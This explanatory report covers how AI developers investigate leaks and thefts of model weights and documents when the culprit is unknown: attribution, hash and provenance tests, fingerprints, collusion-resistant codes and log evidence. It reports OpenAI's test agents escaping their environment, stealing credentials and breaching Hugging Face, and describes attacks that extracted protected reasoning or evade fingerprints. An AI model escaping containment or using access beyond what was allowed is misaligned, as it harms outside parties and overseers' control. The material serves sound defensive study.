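# How AI developers report, investigate and act on leaks and thefts when the source is unknown

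## What it means for the source of a leak or theft to be unknown

Artificial intelligence (AI) developers hold material that other people want, including trained models, the code behind them, and confidential documents about research, testing and business plans. An incident is unattributed when a developer discovers that some of this material has left its control, or that somebody has been inside its systems, but does not know who was responsible. It remains unattributed until somebody establishes the responsible party to the standard that the decision at hand requires. Attribution is a reasoned judgement about who caused an incident. It can stop at a machine or an account, or go further, to a person or to whoever sponsored that person. Whether the source counts as unknown therefore depends on the decision, since a developer may have enough evidence to close an account but far too little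 to accuse its holder of a crime.

Much of the writing on AI governance uses the word "incident" differently from security practitioners. In *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, Wei and Heim (2025) define incidents as events that caused real-world harm or could have caused it, and they exclude cases in which outsiders compromise an AI system. Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2026), a yearly study of security failures, defines an incident as any event that compromises the integrity, confidentiality or availability of an information asset, and a breach as an incident with confirmed disclosure of data to an unauthorised party. By Verizon's definitions, a developer that finds an unprotected server, but no sign that anyone downloaded from it, has had an incident but not yet a breach.

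### What an AI developer can lose

Model weights are the numbers, often billions of them, that training adjusts and that together make up a trained model. The research organisation RAND (2024) interviewed 32 experts for a study of how to prevent the exfiltration of weights, meaning their unauthorised transfer out of an organisation's systems. According to the study, a thief would want the weights above everything else because they are the product of all the expensive parts of training: computing power, data and improvements in method. Reported training costs at the time were $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. A rival would have to spend similar amounts to reproduce the weights. A thief who has them needs only the model's architecture (its structure before training), which the thief might infer from the weights, and computing power to run the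 model, which RAND put at less than half a cent per thousand tokens (about 750 words).

Other assets leak differently from weights. Weights can run to terabytes, so an unusual copy is easier to notice. An architecture is far less information, and RAND pointed out that an engineer can carry it out in their head. Many more people also need to know it. Source code and training data can leak too, as can documents such as research notes, safety test results, plans for unreleased models, descriptions of the company's own defences, and executives' travel arrangements. The more people who can open a document, the more who could have leaked it. According to The Indian Express' *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years*, anybody at OpenAI who could access its code could also see the technical details of many company projects.

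A developer cannot recall a copied model. Copying leaves the original in place, so finding one copy gives the developer nothing back and reveals little about how many others exist. While a model runs only on the developer's computers, the developer can watch how people use it, ban an account or tighten a safeguard. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* describes how that oversight weakens once people run a model on their own hardware, as anyone with stolen weights can. Many safeguards also sit in the weights or in layers closely tied to them, and a research agenda, *AI Security Priorities* (2026), warns that an adversary with the weights could strip the safeguards out and redistribute the model at scale. A court can order a known holder to delete a copy, but it can do little about a holder nobody has identified.

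RAND counted at least one case, "and arguably two", in which one of the most capable models of its time had leaked irreversibly, and cited press reports about a Meta model in March 2023 and a Mistral model in January 2024. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) found no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025. The two findings are compatible if a leak by someone who held the file legitimately does not count as theft. The second finding is less reassuring than it looks, because many of the national security experts RAND consulted said that the vast majority of the best-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public.

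### Copying a model and imitating it

Adversarial distillation can capture much of a model's value without access to its weights. Distillation is a common technique in which one model, the student, learns from data that another model, the teacher, produces. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation*, published in November 2026, defines the adversarial kind as the use of a model's outputs without authorisation to train another with similar capabilities. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) explains that in practice this means querying a model millions of times through its API, the interface by which other software sends it requests, and collecting the answers as training data.

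OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* describes one such campaign, in which operators set out to extract protected reasoning, the internal record of a model working through a task, which OpenAI withholds from users. They manipulated their exchanges with the model until it reproduced the reasoning, without breaking the encryption protecting it, compromising a database or gaining direct access to stored conversations. In OpenAI's later tests, automated attacks recovered reasoning from an earlier request 54.0% of the time against GPT-6 Astra with its original safeguards, and 0.2% of the time against the updated GPT-6.2 Astra. Such reasoning can be useful for training other models. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Strengthens AI Model Safeguards Against Unauthorised Attacks* reports an internal OpenAI study in which student models trained on exact reasoning generally did better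 on cybersecurity benchmarks than those trained on summaries of it.

RAND lists distillation alongside direct theft of weights as an attack vector because its study covers mimicry as well as copying, but the two leave investigators quite different evidence. Someone who copies weights has to reach the stored files and move a very large amount of data, and may leave traces in storage logs, network records and the account that opened the files. If the copy turns up later, the developer can compare its weights with the original. In distillation, the developer's own systems send out answers in normal operation, one request at a time, and no stored file leaves. The evidence is in registrations, payments and query logs, which the developer already holds but has to separate from those of honest customers. The student model has its own weights, so comparing them with the original's cannot show whether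 it was distilled. Similar behaviour is weaker evidence, particularly as a White House memo quoted in ASIS International's *Distillation AI Systems* describes products that only "appear to perform comparably on select benchmarks".

The accounts may not reveal who is behind them. ASIS International describes a congressional report which found that Chinese users and firms had kept their access to American models through proxies, resellers and overseas intermediaries. A developer can still act against the accounts, and OpenAI reported doing so against thousands to tens of thousands of them each week.

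### What left, how, who, and for whom

A leak or theft raises four separate questions: what left, how it left, who took it, and for whom. An investigator can answer one without being able to answer the next, though people who speak of finding the leaker tend to treat them as a single question. The Vocabulary for Event Recording and Incident Sharing (VERIS), the framework behind Verizon's statistics, partly separates these questions. It has different fields for the asset affected, the action and the actor, and nearly every required field accepts "Unknown". The simplest valid record confirms that a security incident took place in a given year and leaves the asset, action, actor and method of discovery unknown.

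Suppose a developer finds several pages of its own source code on a public forum. It can identify what leaked by comparing the pages with its repository, perhaps within the hour, and still not know how they got out. If the logs then show a download of those pages through a staff account with the correct password, the developer knows how they got out but not who took them. The account's owner could have done it, or a stranger with a stolen password, or a program running under the owner's name.

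Investigators may identify the person who took information without knowing whom that person was acting for, if anyone. On 13 October 2026 the US Justice Department announced the arrest of an OpenAI engineer, whom it charged with hiding an audio recorder in an executive conference room. The Indian Express reports that, according to a court filing, he had also used an internal AI tool to look up documents about executives' visits to Saudi Arabia, and that he was in regular contact with a Saudi royal who had tried to recruit him for a new AI venture. These are allegations, and even a conviction for planting the device would not by itself establish that anybody had asked him to do it.

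Official statements can answer the last two questions with different degrees of certainty. On 8 September 2026, the National Security Agency (NSA), the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the Federal Bureau of Investigation issued a joint advisory on distillation. The three US agencies named six China-based companies (DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI) and accused them of extracting billions of tokens over millions of interactions since at least late 2024, MeriTalk reported. But they said only that the Chinese government was likely aware, according to Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026). OpenAI was more cautious about the campaign against its protected reasoning. It tied parts of the activity to individuals associated with Moonshot AI but offered no hard evidence for the link, as Johnson (2026)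 noted in *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack*. An outside reader can therefore be fairly sure how the reasoning was taken but much less sure who took it.

### Five candidate sources

When the source of a leak or theft is unknown, it could be an outside intruder, an insider, a supplier or customer with access, the AI developer's own mistake, or an AI agent acting without instruction.

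Outside intruders include criminal groups, lone hackers and governments. Verizon's *VERIS Actors* also counts former employees as outsiders. RAND lists 38 attack vectors, from unpatched software to an armed break-in. Insiders are people the organisation has given access, such as employees, contractors and interns, and RAND's experts generally agreed that they are a significant source of risk. The two categories can overlap, because an outsider may bribe or blackmail an employee, or plant someone in a job.

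VERIS classes suppliers and customers as partners, meaning any third party with a business relationship to the organisation. Verizon found third-party involvement in 48% of the breaches in its 2026 data, but a third party can be involved in a breach without being responsible for it. VERIS counts a partner as the actor only if the partner initiated the incident, so a hosting company is not the actor when an attacker gets in through it.

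Mistakes deserve their own place on the list because investigators who look only for a thief may overlook the possibility that there was none. Strictly speaking, a mistake is part of how a leak happened, since VERIS classes error as an action. *Recital 115* (2024), an explanatory passage in the EU AI Act, lists accidental leakage separately from unauthorised release and theft. Ordinary habits make such accidents easy. Verizon found that 67% of those who used unauthorised AI services on company devices did so through non-corporate accounts. Source code was the most common type of material they submitted, and research and technical documentation appeared in 3.2% of the policy violations.

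AI agents are programs that use a model to carry out tasks with some independence, often with access to files, passwords and the internet. An agent is neither an employee nor an outsider, so it fits none of the older categories well. OpenAI's own agents carried out the July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, so the possibility that an agent is responsible is no longer theoretical. The Straits Times' *OpenAI’s rogue agents probed Hugging Face for weaknesses* reports that outside researchers have linked the company's agents to further incidents, and that OpenAI acknowledged some of these incidents only after third parties had made them public.

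A hypothetical case shows how hard the five can be to tell apart. A report on the safety tests of an unreleased model appears on a file-sharing site, posted from a throwaway account. The file would be identical in all five cases. An intruder may have copied it with a stolen password. An employee may have leaked it because they thought the public should read it. A testing contractor who had a copy may have passed it on. Someone may have opened the folder to anyone with the link, and a stranger found it. Or an agent told to get comments on the draft may have uploaded it to a site it could reach.

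General breach statistics do little to identify the source of a leak or theft. In Verizon's data, external actors account for 78% of breaches in education and 95% in manufacturing, but most attackers in both sectors want money, and the motives for stealing an unreleased model may be quite different. VERIS's *Threat Actors* tells analysts to record "Unknown" when they cannot tell whether the actor was internal, external or a partner, and "Unknown" is a formal category in VERIS and a legitimate finding.

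### Four dates

An incident of this kind has at least four dates: when it occurred, when somebody detected it, when the developer reported it, and when somebody attributed it. VERIS splits the first into the initial compromise and the first removal of data, and an intruder can wait a long time between the two. In VCDB, a public collection of incidents coded in VERIS, the units for these intervals range from seconds to years and include "Unknown".

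Developers may detect a leak or theft very late. According to RAND, most advanced persistent threats, meaning skilled intruders who settle into a network and stay hidden, go undiscovered for years. Delays can occur even when a developer monitors its own service. The earliest activity OpenAI observed in the campaign against its protected reasoning dates from the first week of July 2026, and the company published its account on 30 September. Developers may also report to different audiences on different dates, and legal reporting deadlines make it important to record what the developer knew and when.

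Events may also come to light out of order. The Straits Times reports that OpenAI disclosed on 21 July that its agents had bypassed internal controls and reached the open internet, and in August that they had also stolen a Hugging Face user's digital credential in May. In September an independent researcher, Jonas Wiedermann-Moeller, found evidence that the agents had taken over two user accounts and used them to probe the site as early as 13 May. The public therefore knew that OpenAI's agents were behind the larger July breach about two months before anyone revealed this earlier probing. Wiedermann-Moeller argued that catching the probing in May could have prevented the July breach. That is plausible, but it is a judgement made in hindsight, and the researchers who reviewed his evidence stressed that nothing showed the May attempt had succeeded.

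A developer has to act after it detects a leak or theft but before it knows who was responsible, and it may never find out. It can replace a stolen password without knowing who stole it, but it can hardly dismiss an engineer for the theft without knowing who did it. Most decisions after a leak fall somewhere between these two. For each one, the developer has to judge whether it must identify the source first and, if so, how certain it needs to be.

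## Confirming that leaked material is genuine and tracing the copy

When files that look like a developer's own appear on a forum or a seller's page, the developer has to find out whether they are genuine. A seller can rename a freely available model and claim it was stolen, and a memo is easy to forge. If the files are genuine, the developer also needs to identify the version, because that determines who could have had a copy.

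### From an alleged leak to a list of holders

An investigator first has to obtain a sample lawfully. In most countries, a developer has no right to break into a computer even if its own stolen file is on it, and paying a seller raises separate legal questions. An investigator who downloads the leak as a torrent can also spread it by accident, because most torrent programs upload pieces of a file to other users while downloading it.

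The quickest check is to compare hashes. A hash is a short string of characters that a program computes from a file's contents. Identical files have the same hash, and changing even one character produces a different one. If the sample's hash matches that of a file in the developer's archive, the sample is genuine and the archive shows which version it is. A mismatch doesn't prove that the sample is fake, because someone may have saved a document in another format or compressed a model. The investigator then has to compare the text or, for a model, its weights or behaviour.

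The LLaMA leak was easy to confirm because the files were unaltered. Meta announced LLaMA, a family of language models, in February 2023. CyberScoop's *Powerful Meta large language model widely available online* reported that the four models had 7 to 65 billion parameters (individual weights) and that Meta gave them only to researchers it approved case by case. On 3 March, a torrent of the weights appeared on the forum 4chan. *Meta AI language model LLaMA leak online misuse* (a copy of an article in The Verge) reported that a researcher matched the leaked files to Meta's official version, and that Meta would not discuss their authenticity or origin. Vice's *Facebook's Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online* reported that Meta did not deny the leak when asked about it. Meta came close to confirming the leak in its takedown requests, one of which called a published copy an unauthorised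 distribution of Meta's property.

Once the developer knows the version, it can list everyone who held it. The list should include outside recipients, staff and contractors who could open the stored file, suppliers whose servers kept a copy, and any AI agents with access. It can be long. In June 2023, Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley wrote to Meta to ask how many researchers it had approved to receive the weights (U.S. Senate, 2023). The list shows where the copy could have come from, but it may not include the culprit, because an intruder would not be on it.

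### Comparing the weights of two models

People who copy a model often alter it before they pass it on. They may fine-tune it, which means training it further on new data, or quantise it, which means rounding its weights so that it runs on cheaper hardware. They may merge it with another model by blending the two sets of weights. Each of these alterations changes the hash, so the investigator then needs a provenance test, which checks whether one model derives from another.

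Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *Independence Tests for Language Models*, built such a test on the fact that every model starts training from random numbers. Their null hypothesis, the assumption that the test can reject, is that two models started from independent random numbers. Two models trained on the same data from different random starts therefore count as independent, as does a student model distilled from its teacher's answers.

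The test relies on the order of a model's hidden units, the thousands of intermediate values it computes in each layer. This order is arbitrary, because shuffling the units along with their weights does not change the model's answers. The unit orders of two unrelated models should therefore match no better than chance. A fine-tuned copy inherits its parent's order, so each of its units still resembles the parent's unit in the same position.

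In the basic version, the investigator measures how similar the two models are, then shuffles the units of one model T times and measures again after each shuffle. If the models are independent, the original measurement is equally likely to take any rank among the T + 1 results. Its rank therefore gives a p-value, the probability of a match at least this close if the models were independent. The lowest possible p-value is 1/(T + 1), or 0.01 with 99 shuffles.

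A faster version avoids that floor. It pairs each unit in one model with its closest counterpart in the other and measures how well the pairing follows the original order. This gives each layer a p-value directly. Fisher's method then combines the L layers by summing −2 ln p across them and comparing the total with a chi-squared distribution with 2L degrees of freedom.

Zhu and colleagues ran these tests on the 210 possible pairs of 21 public models that shared an architecture. The tests identified all 69 pairs whose models had a common origin. In the examples the researchers tabulated, the faster version gave related pairs p-values below 2.2 × 10⁻³⁰⁸, the smallest number their software could represent. Fine-tuning did little to hide a common origin. Llemma's developers made it by training Meta's Llama 2 on another 750 billion tokens, 37.5% as many as Llama 2 was first trained on, and the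 tests still linked the two models.

*From Representations to Computational Trajectories* (October 2026) compares weight-based and other methods. Two methods that read a model's parameters, PCS and ICS, gave clearly lower similarity scores for some fine-tuned models. Scores from another method, TrFP, stayed close to 1 for all of them and held steady after pruning, the removal of parts of a model. But a lower score does not necessarily mean that the evidence has gone. A score such as 0.7 is hard to interpret without knowing the scores for unrelated models. Zhu and colleagues found that the raw distance between weights, which earlier researchers had dismissed as unreliable, separated related from unrelated pairs once they compared it with the distances after shuffling.

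Deliberate evasion is a bigger problem than fine-tuning. A thief can defeat the exact test by shuffling the hidden units after fine-tuning, which doesn't change the model's answers. Zhu and colleagues designed a second test to deal with this. Many models pass the input to each unit through two sets of weights and multiply the results. The researchers conjecture that reordering one set preserves the model's answers only if the other is reordered in the same way. The second test pairs up the two models' units twice, once using each set, and checks whether the pairings agree. It still linked a model to its parent after the researchers retrained from scratch any one of its 32 feed-forward blocks, which are a main component of each layer.

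The second test has no mathematical guarantee, but its results on 141 unrelated pairs of models were spread about as evenly as true p-values would be. The researchers also trained two nearly identical models on the same data from different random starts. Across four stages of training, the test gave values between 0.027 and 0.809. The lowest would count as significant at the usual 5% level, even though the models were independent. Related pairs typically gave values below 10⁻⁶⁰, so an investigator can set a much stricter threshold than 5% and still detect them. The tests also work on individual layers, so one layer offered as a sample may be enough to check a seller's claim.

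Zhu and colleagues used a real case, the "miqu" leak. VentureBeat's *Mistral CEO confirms leak of new open source AI model* reports that a user called "Miqu Dev" posted a model named miqu-1-70b on Hugging Face on or about 28 January 2024, and that an anonymous user linked to it on 4chan the same day. The model used the same prompt format as those of the French developer Mistral, and people guessed that its name stood for "Mistral quantised". Some suspected that Mistral had leaked it on purpose, while others suspected an employee or a customer. A few days later, Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, blamed an "over-enthusiastic employee" of an early-access customer. He said the leaked file was a quantised and watermarked copy of an old model that Mistral had retrained from Llama 2.

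When Zhu and colleagues compared miqu with the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, the p-value again fell below the smallest number their software could represent. Two other models of the same size gave p-values of 0.571 and 0.539. This supports Mensch's account of the model's origin and suggests that quantisation had not made that origin undetectable. The result does not show that Mistral made miqu, because Llama 2 was publicly available and anyone could have built on it. Mistral could settle that by comparing the leaked file with its own copy.

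The tests also cannot tell whether one model was derived from the other or both were derived from a third. This makes them a poor way to work out when a model leaked. Developers save many versions during a training run, and all of them start from the same random weights, so the tests would show each one as related to the leaked copy. To identify the version that leaked, the developer would have to measure which one is closest to the leaked copy.

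### Testing a model through its answers

If whoever has the model keeps the weights private and sells access to it, the developer can only send prompts and study the answers, which researchers call black-box testing. The evidence can be a signal that the developer planted before the leak or a trait that the model already has, which the developer can look for afterwards. Researchers do not agree on what to call these. *Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models* (2026) calls a planted signal a watermark and a natural trait a fingerprint, but Zhu and colleagues call a planted signal a fingerprint.

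Tests that rely on natural traits make a noticeable number of errors. *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (2025) tested for such traits with sets of 1,000 prompts, each an unfinished sentence of five to twenty words. On one benchmark, precision (the share of reported matches that are correct) was between 0.98 and 1.00, and recall (the share of derived models that the test catches) was between 0.83 and 0.86, depending on the prompts. On the other benchmark, precision was 0.93 to 0.95 and recall was 0.66 to 0.68, so roughly one match in seventeen was wrong and the test missed about a third of the derived models. Wrong matches may be more common in practice, because precision falls when most of the models tested are unrelated.

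Similar answers can also mislead. Zhu and colleagues compared the probabilities that models assign to the next word and found that CodeLlama, which derives from Llama 2, differed from it more than two independently trained models did. *Fingerprinting LLMs via Prompt Injection* (2025) warns that a fingerprint may match a model with a different origin or disappear after further training or quantisation. Comparing answers is difficult partly because a model can express one idea in many ways, and a new system prompt (the standing instructions its operator gives it) can change the wording. *Stemma* (2026) tries to avoid this problem by reducing a model's answers to a fixed set of choices and comparing those.

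Researchers usually test such methods on models whose ancestry they know. *Reading Between the Lines* (2025) used LeafBench, which contains 149 models derived from seven originals by fine-tuning, merging, distillation and other changes. It scored methods by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen related pair is scored as more similar than a randomly chosen unrelated pair. AUC helps rank methods, but it averages over every threshold. A developer with one suspect model has to choose a threshold and needs to know the error rates at that threshold.

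A planted fingerprint can give a much clearer result. The developer trains the model to give a particular response to a secret prompt, such as completing a random string of characters. An unrelated model is very unlikely to produce the right string by accident, so a correct response is strong evidence that the model came from the developer's. Failure to produce the string is only weak evidence that it didn't, because the fingerprint may have been lost.

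Quantisation seems to damage fingerprints least. *FPEdit* (2025) reports that its fingerprints survived quantisation almost perfectly, and *Prompt2Fingerprint* (2026) found that its own still worked. Most of the models in *Prompt2Fingerprint* also kept their fingerprints after fine-tuning on two public datasets. But such tests tend to use modest amounts of new training. *The Shape of Ownership* (2026), for instance, used at most three passes through a dataset in its fine-tuning tests, and took 38,400 examples from one of them. That is tiny compared with the 750 billion tokens that went into Llemma, so these results are weak evidence of whether fingerprints would survive retraining by a thief with a large computing budget.

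Merging weakens planted fingerprints more predictably, because it dilutes the weights that hold them. *FPEdit* blended a fingerprinted Llama 2 model with a clean one and found that fewer fingerprints survived as the clean model's share rose. But those planted with a method called UTF all survived at every ratio, probably because UTF used tokens that had hardly featured in training, so the clean model had little to overwrite them with. Testing a single ratio can therefore make fingerprints look more durable than they are. *From Bits to Beliefs* (2026) varied the fingerprinted model's share from 10% to 90%.

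People can make all of these changes without trying to remove a fingerprint. Most evaluations have concentrated on such innocent alterations, according to *Are Robust LLM Fingerprints Adversarially Robust?* (Nasery, Contente and colleagues, 2025). Nasery, Contente and colleagues designed attacks for a dishonest operator who runs someone else's model and wants to avoid detection. The attacks completely bypassed ten recent fingerprinting schemes while keeping the model useful to its customers. A careful thief can probably do the same, so a developer should not clear a suspect model just because it fails to respond to the secret prompts.

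### Marking each recipient's copy

These tests can connect a leaked model to its original, but they cannot distinguish between identical copies that the developer gave to different people. To tell copies apart, the developer has to make them different beforehand, for example by varying a few phrases in each copy of a document or planting different responses in each copy of a model. Each place with two possible versions carries one bit of information.

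Suppose a developer sends a confidential report to 200 people. It could write eight of the sentences in two versions each, which gives 2⁸ = 256 combinations, enough for each recipient to get a different one. Seven sentences would give only 128. The developer would record who received which combination. If one recipient posts the report unchanged, the developer can identify the copy from those eight sentences.

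With eight bits, however, a randomly garbled mark has a 78% chance of matching a real recipient, probably the wrong one, because the developer has assigned 200 of the 256 combinations. With 32 bits, that chance falls to about one in 21 million. The extra bits also let the developer choose combinations that differ in many places, so it can still recognise a mark after someone has paraphrased a few sentences.

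### When recipients combine their copies

Recipients who collude can defeat even a long mark by comparing their copies and changing the places where they differ. Suppose recipient 1 has the mark 00000001 and recipient 2 has 00000010. Only the last two bits differ, and if the pair set both to 1, they produce 00000011, the mark of recipient 3, who was not involved. Comparing copies does not reveal the parts of the mark that are the same in both, and codes that resist collusion rely on this.

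Tardos (2003), in *Optimal Probabilistic Fingerprint Codes*, solved the problem by assigning marks at random and accusing people according to a score. For each position in the mark, the developer secretly draws a probability p and gives each recipient a 1 with that probability and a 0 otherwise. At each position where a leaked copy has a 1, a recipient who also has a 1 gains √((1 − p)/p) points, and one who has a 0 loses √(p/(1 − p)). A shared 1 therefore adds more points when p is low and fewer recipients are likely to have it.

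The average score of an innocent recipient is zero, because the expected gain, p × √((1 − p)/p), and the expected loss, (1 − p) × √(p/(1 − p)), both equal √(p(1 − p)). Colluders must build the leaked copy from their own marks, so their combined score tends to rise as the marks get longer, whatever mixture they choose. The developer accuses anyone whose score passes a threshold, which is meant to catch at least one colluder but may miss the others.

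A code that can withstand collusion must be long. *Tardos code length experimental assessment* gives Tardos's original condition as m > 100 × c² × ln(n/ε), where m is the number of positions, c the largest number of colluders the code must withstand, n the number of recipients and ε the total risk of accusing an innocent one. For three colluders among 200 recipients and a total risk of 1%, the minimum is 100 × 9 × ln(20,000), or about 8,900 positions. For ten colluders, it is about 99,000. The formula divides the risk among all 200 recipients because checking more people creates more chances of a false accusation.

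Later researchers found that the constant of 100 could be lowered to 4π² or 38, which reduces the 8,900 positions to about 3,500 or 3,400. Blayer and Tassa, in *Improved Versions of Tardos' Fingerprinting Scheme*, cut the length by a factor of about four, which would leave about 2,200. The length must still grow with the square of the number of colluders, because Tardos proved that his codes were as short as possible to within a constant factor. A ten-page memo has perhaps 5,000 words, so it cannot hold thousands of independent changes without becoming unreadable. A model with billions of weights has far more room for such changes.

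*Scalable Fingerprinting of Large Language Models* (2025) adapts these ideas to copies of models. It plants each fingerprint, a distinctive response to a particular prompt, in a random subset of copies. If every copy had its own fingerprints, colluders could send the same prompt to several copies, notice when one answered differently, and suppress that answer. Whenever a suspect model gives a planted response, the investigator adds a point to every copy that contains that fingerprint. With enough fingerprints, the source gets the highest score. The paper proves that this works even against colluders, and the number of fingerprints needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of copies.

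*BlackCATT* (2026) compared ordinary marks with marks designed to resist collusion in federated learning, where several data owners train a model together and each holds a copy. Ordinary marks identified a single leaker about as well as the collusion-resistant ones, but they failed to find the culprits when data owners averaged their copies. The paper also notes that a participant could leak a copy from an earlier round of training, which would perform less well but carry weaker protection. *ZK-Trace* (2026) put Tardos codes into models that monitor interference with satellite navigation. It acknowledges that a leaker can evade tracing by using the marked copy to train a new model, which will not contain the mark.

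### From a marked copy to its holder

The LLaMA leaker seems to have accidentally left a mark that could identify who received the copy. Shawn Presser, an AI researcher who posts online as shawwn, began downloading the torrent and found a working download link among its files. He concluded that Meta had sent this link to the leaker and could probably identify that person by looking through the links it had issued. He inferred this from how the approval process appeared to work, without inside knowledge of Meta's records.

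Presser says he used a researcher's link to download LLaMA directly from Meta and told others about it, and that Meta did not disable the link until almost two hours later. The link evidently worked for anyone who had it. As with a staff account, a record of a download through a researcher's link would therefore not show who downloaded the model.

Mensch similarly did not explain how Mistral had found the person responsible for the miqu leak. The Decoder's *Unintentional AI leak from Mistral becomes an unexpected powerhouse* repeats his statement that the copy was watermarked. If each customer received a differently marked copy, the watermark could have led Mistral to the customer, but it would not normally have identified one employee there. Mistral or the customer would have needed other evidence for that, such as access records or an admission.

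The leak may also have come from the developer's own systems. *ZK-Trace* notes that its server keeps the copies it issues, so the mark cannot show whether a copy leaked from the server or from its recipient. If a developer sends a marked model to a testing contractor and keeps a duplicate, an intruder at either organisation could steal a file with the contractor's mark. The mark is a good reason to examine the contractor's systems, but the developer has to examine its own too before accusing the contractor.

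## Preserving evidence and reconstructing what happened

A developer can use a marked copy or a list of holders to decide where to look. To find out what happened there, investigators need computer records from the time, which must be preserved until someone reads them.

### Which records answer which questions

Suppose model weights turn up for sale and the developer traces the version to one of its storage servers. The server's access log shows that an engineer's account opened the weights at 2 a.m. on a Sunday. That gives investigators an account to examine, but engineers open weights as part of their work, so the log entry does not show that the file left the network.

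Network records list the connections between machines, including when each took place and how much data it carried. If the server sent four terabytes to an unfamiliar address soon after 2 a.m., that is probably when the weights were copied out. Most connections are encrypted, so the records rarely show what was sent, and investigators have to infer it from the size and timing.

Neither log shows whether the engineer or somebody else was using the engineer's account. Investigators therefore check records about credentials, the passwords, keys and tokens that prove identity to a computer system. These records may show which device the login came from and whether anyone had recently reset the password. A login from a device not previously used with the account would point towards a stolen password, although the engineer might have a new laptop.

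If the account belongs to an AI agent, there should also be a transcript of the agent's instructions, the reasoning it wrote out, and the commands it ran. The transcript is usually the best evidence of whether anyone told the agent to take the file, which an access log cannot show.

Investigators combine all these records into one timeline, which works only if the clocks agree. If the storage server's clock runs ten minutes fast, the transfer may appear to have begun before anyone opened the file.

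Many organisations never create the records that matter most for AI systems. In slides for a workshop run by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), Amazon Web Services (2026) listed records its customers lack, including logs of prompts and answers, model version histories, records of access to training data, and traces of agents' decisions. It warned, "If not collected before the incident, it does not exist." In an abstract that NIST (2026) published for the workshop, Robert Saul of Amazon Web Services added that organisations were deploying AI systems faster than they were updating their incident response plans.

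### What Hugging Face could see

On 16 July 2026, Hugging Face announced that somebody had broken into part of its production infrastructure, the computers that run the live site. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the intruder got in through the systems that process datasets, collected credentials and spread to several groups of internal machines over a weekend. The company knew that the intruder had reached a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials, but was still working out whether the intrusion had affected customers' or partners' data.

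An AI system that sorts Hugging Face's security alerts helped reveal the intrusion by connecting several signals. The company then had AI agents analyse a log of more than 17,000 events from the attack, because there were far too many for people to read quickly. The agents reconstructed the timeline, listed the credentials that the intruder had touched, extracted traces that defenders could use to recognise the same intruder elsewhere, and separated real damage from decoy activity. Hugging Face said this took hours instead of the usual days.

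Hugging Face first tried to analyse the log with leading models from commercial providers. The log was full of real attack commands, and the providers' safeguards blocked the requests because they could not distinguish somebody investigating an attack from somebody carrying one out. The company switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model (one whose weights anyone can download), and ran it on its own machines. This also kept the log, and the credentials in it, inside the company. Hugging Face now advises other organisations to vet such a model before they need it.

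Hugging Face learned a great deal from all this work about what the intruder had done but little about who it was. The company described an autonomous system of agents that took many thousands of actions from many short-lived sandboxes, which are isolated computing environments. It did not know which model powered the agents. It considered two possibilities: a commercial model whose safeguards somebody had bypassed, and an open-weight model with no restrictions. The commands that a server records look the same whichever model wrote them.

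### How OpenAI made the link

OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer, to ask whether the intruder had reached OpenAI's data. According to OpenAI's technical report, published on 26 August, a monitoring tool alerted the company on 19 July to unusual activity by internal accounts. Responders traced the activity to agents taking a cybersecurity test called ExploitGym. Nothing yet connected the alert to Hugging Face.

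The responders found that the agents had been storing files in a user's account at an outside company, which OpenAI's report calls Organization 1. They preserved files from the account and, on 20 July, found Hugging Face credentials among them. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face to have the credentials replaced and learned that Hugging Face had already replaced two of them during its own response to the break-in. Hugging Face also said its investigation had found the same account and the name of an OpenAI server.

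None of these matches was conclusive alone. The agents had found some of their credentials, including one for the Organization 1 account, exposed on the public internet, where another intruder could have found them too. OpenAI's report therefore treats the matching credentials as a sign that the two companies were possibly investigating the same incident. The name of an OpenAI server might have appeared because OpenAI was a customer, or because somebody had broken into OpenAI first. But finding all of these matches in two unrelated intrusions would have been a remarkable coincidence. On 20 July, OpenAI judged the connection only likely, and the next day it announced that its own models had carried out the attack (OpenAI, 2026).

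OpenAI's records also showed that neither of Hugging Face's two possibilities for the model was right. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) attributes most of the activity to an internal research model comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol. GPT-5.6 Sol also took part. OpenAI had deliberately run both models with reduced safeguards for the test.

Hugging Face's logs showed what the intruder had done, but OpenAI held the records that identified the intruder. Following up the server name might have led Hugging Face to OpenAI, but it would still have needed OpenAI's help to connect the name to particular agents and models. A criminal group would have been very unlikely to get in touch about the credentials.

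OpenAI had also held relevant records for weeks without recognising their importance. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that the company missed several signs that its models were breaking out of their testing environments. On 27 June, a monitoring tool detected agents scanning the internal network. Staff found that the agents were also exchanging messages through a shared server, but the on-call responders advised that nobody needed to stop the test. On 5 July, investigators discovered that agents had gained administrator control of that server. OpenAI said its incident response leaders did not understand the significance of the agents' messages at the time.

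### Preserving evidence during a clean-up

OpenAI's link depended on files that the agents had left publicly accessible. OpenAI had good reason to delete them at once, and a hasty clean-up might have destroyed this evidence, but OpenAI preserved the files as part of removing them.

Other clean-up measures carry the same risk. Hugging Face rebuilt the machines that the intruder had compromised. OpenAI also reinstalled compromised machines, removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created, and disabled 311 repositories that the agents had used to exchange messages. Such measures make it harder for an intruder to return. But restarting a machine clears its memory, which may hold the only trace of a program the intruder was running, and reinstalling it can overwrite the disk. Deleting an account may delete its history. Investigators who want this evidence have to copy it first, while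 the intruder may still be active. On 5 July OpenAI made a reasonable compromise by taking its shared server offline, keeping the server's storage, and revoking the agents' credentials.

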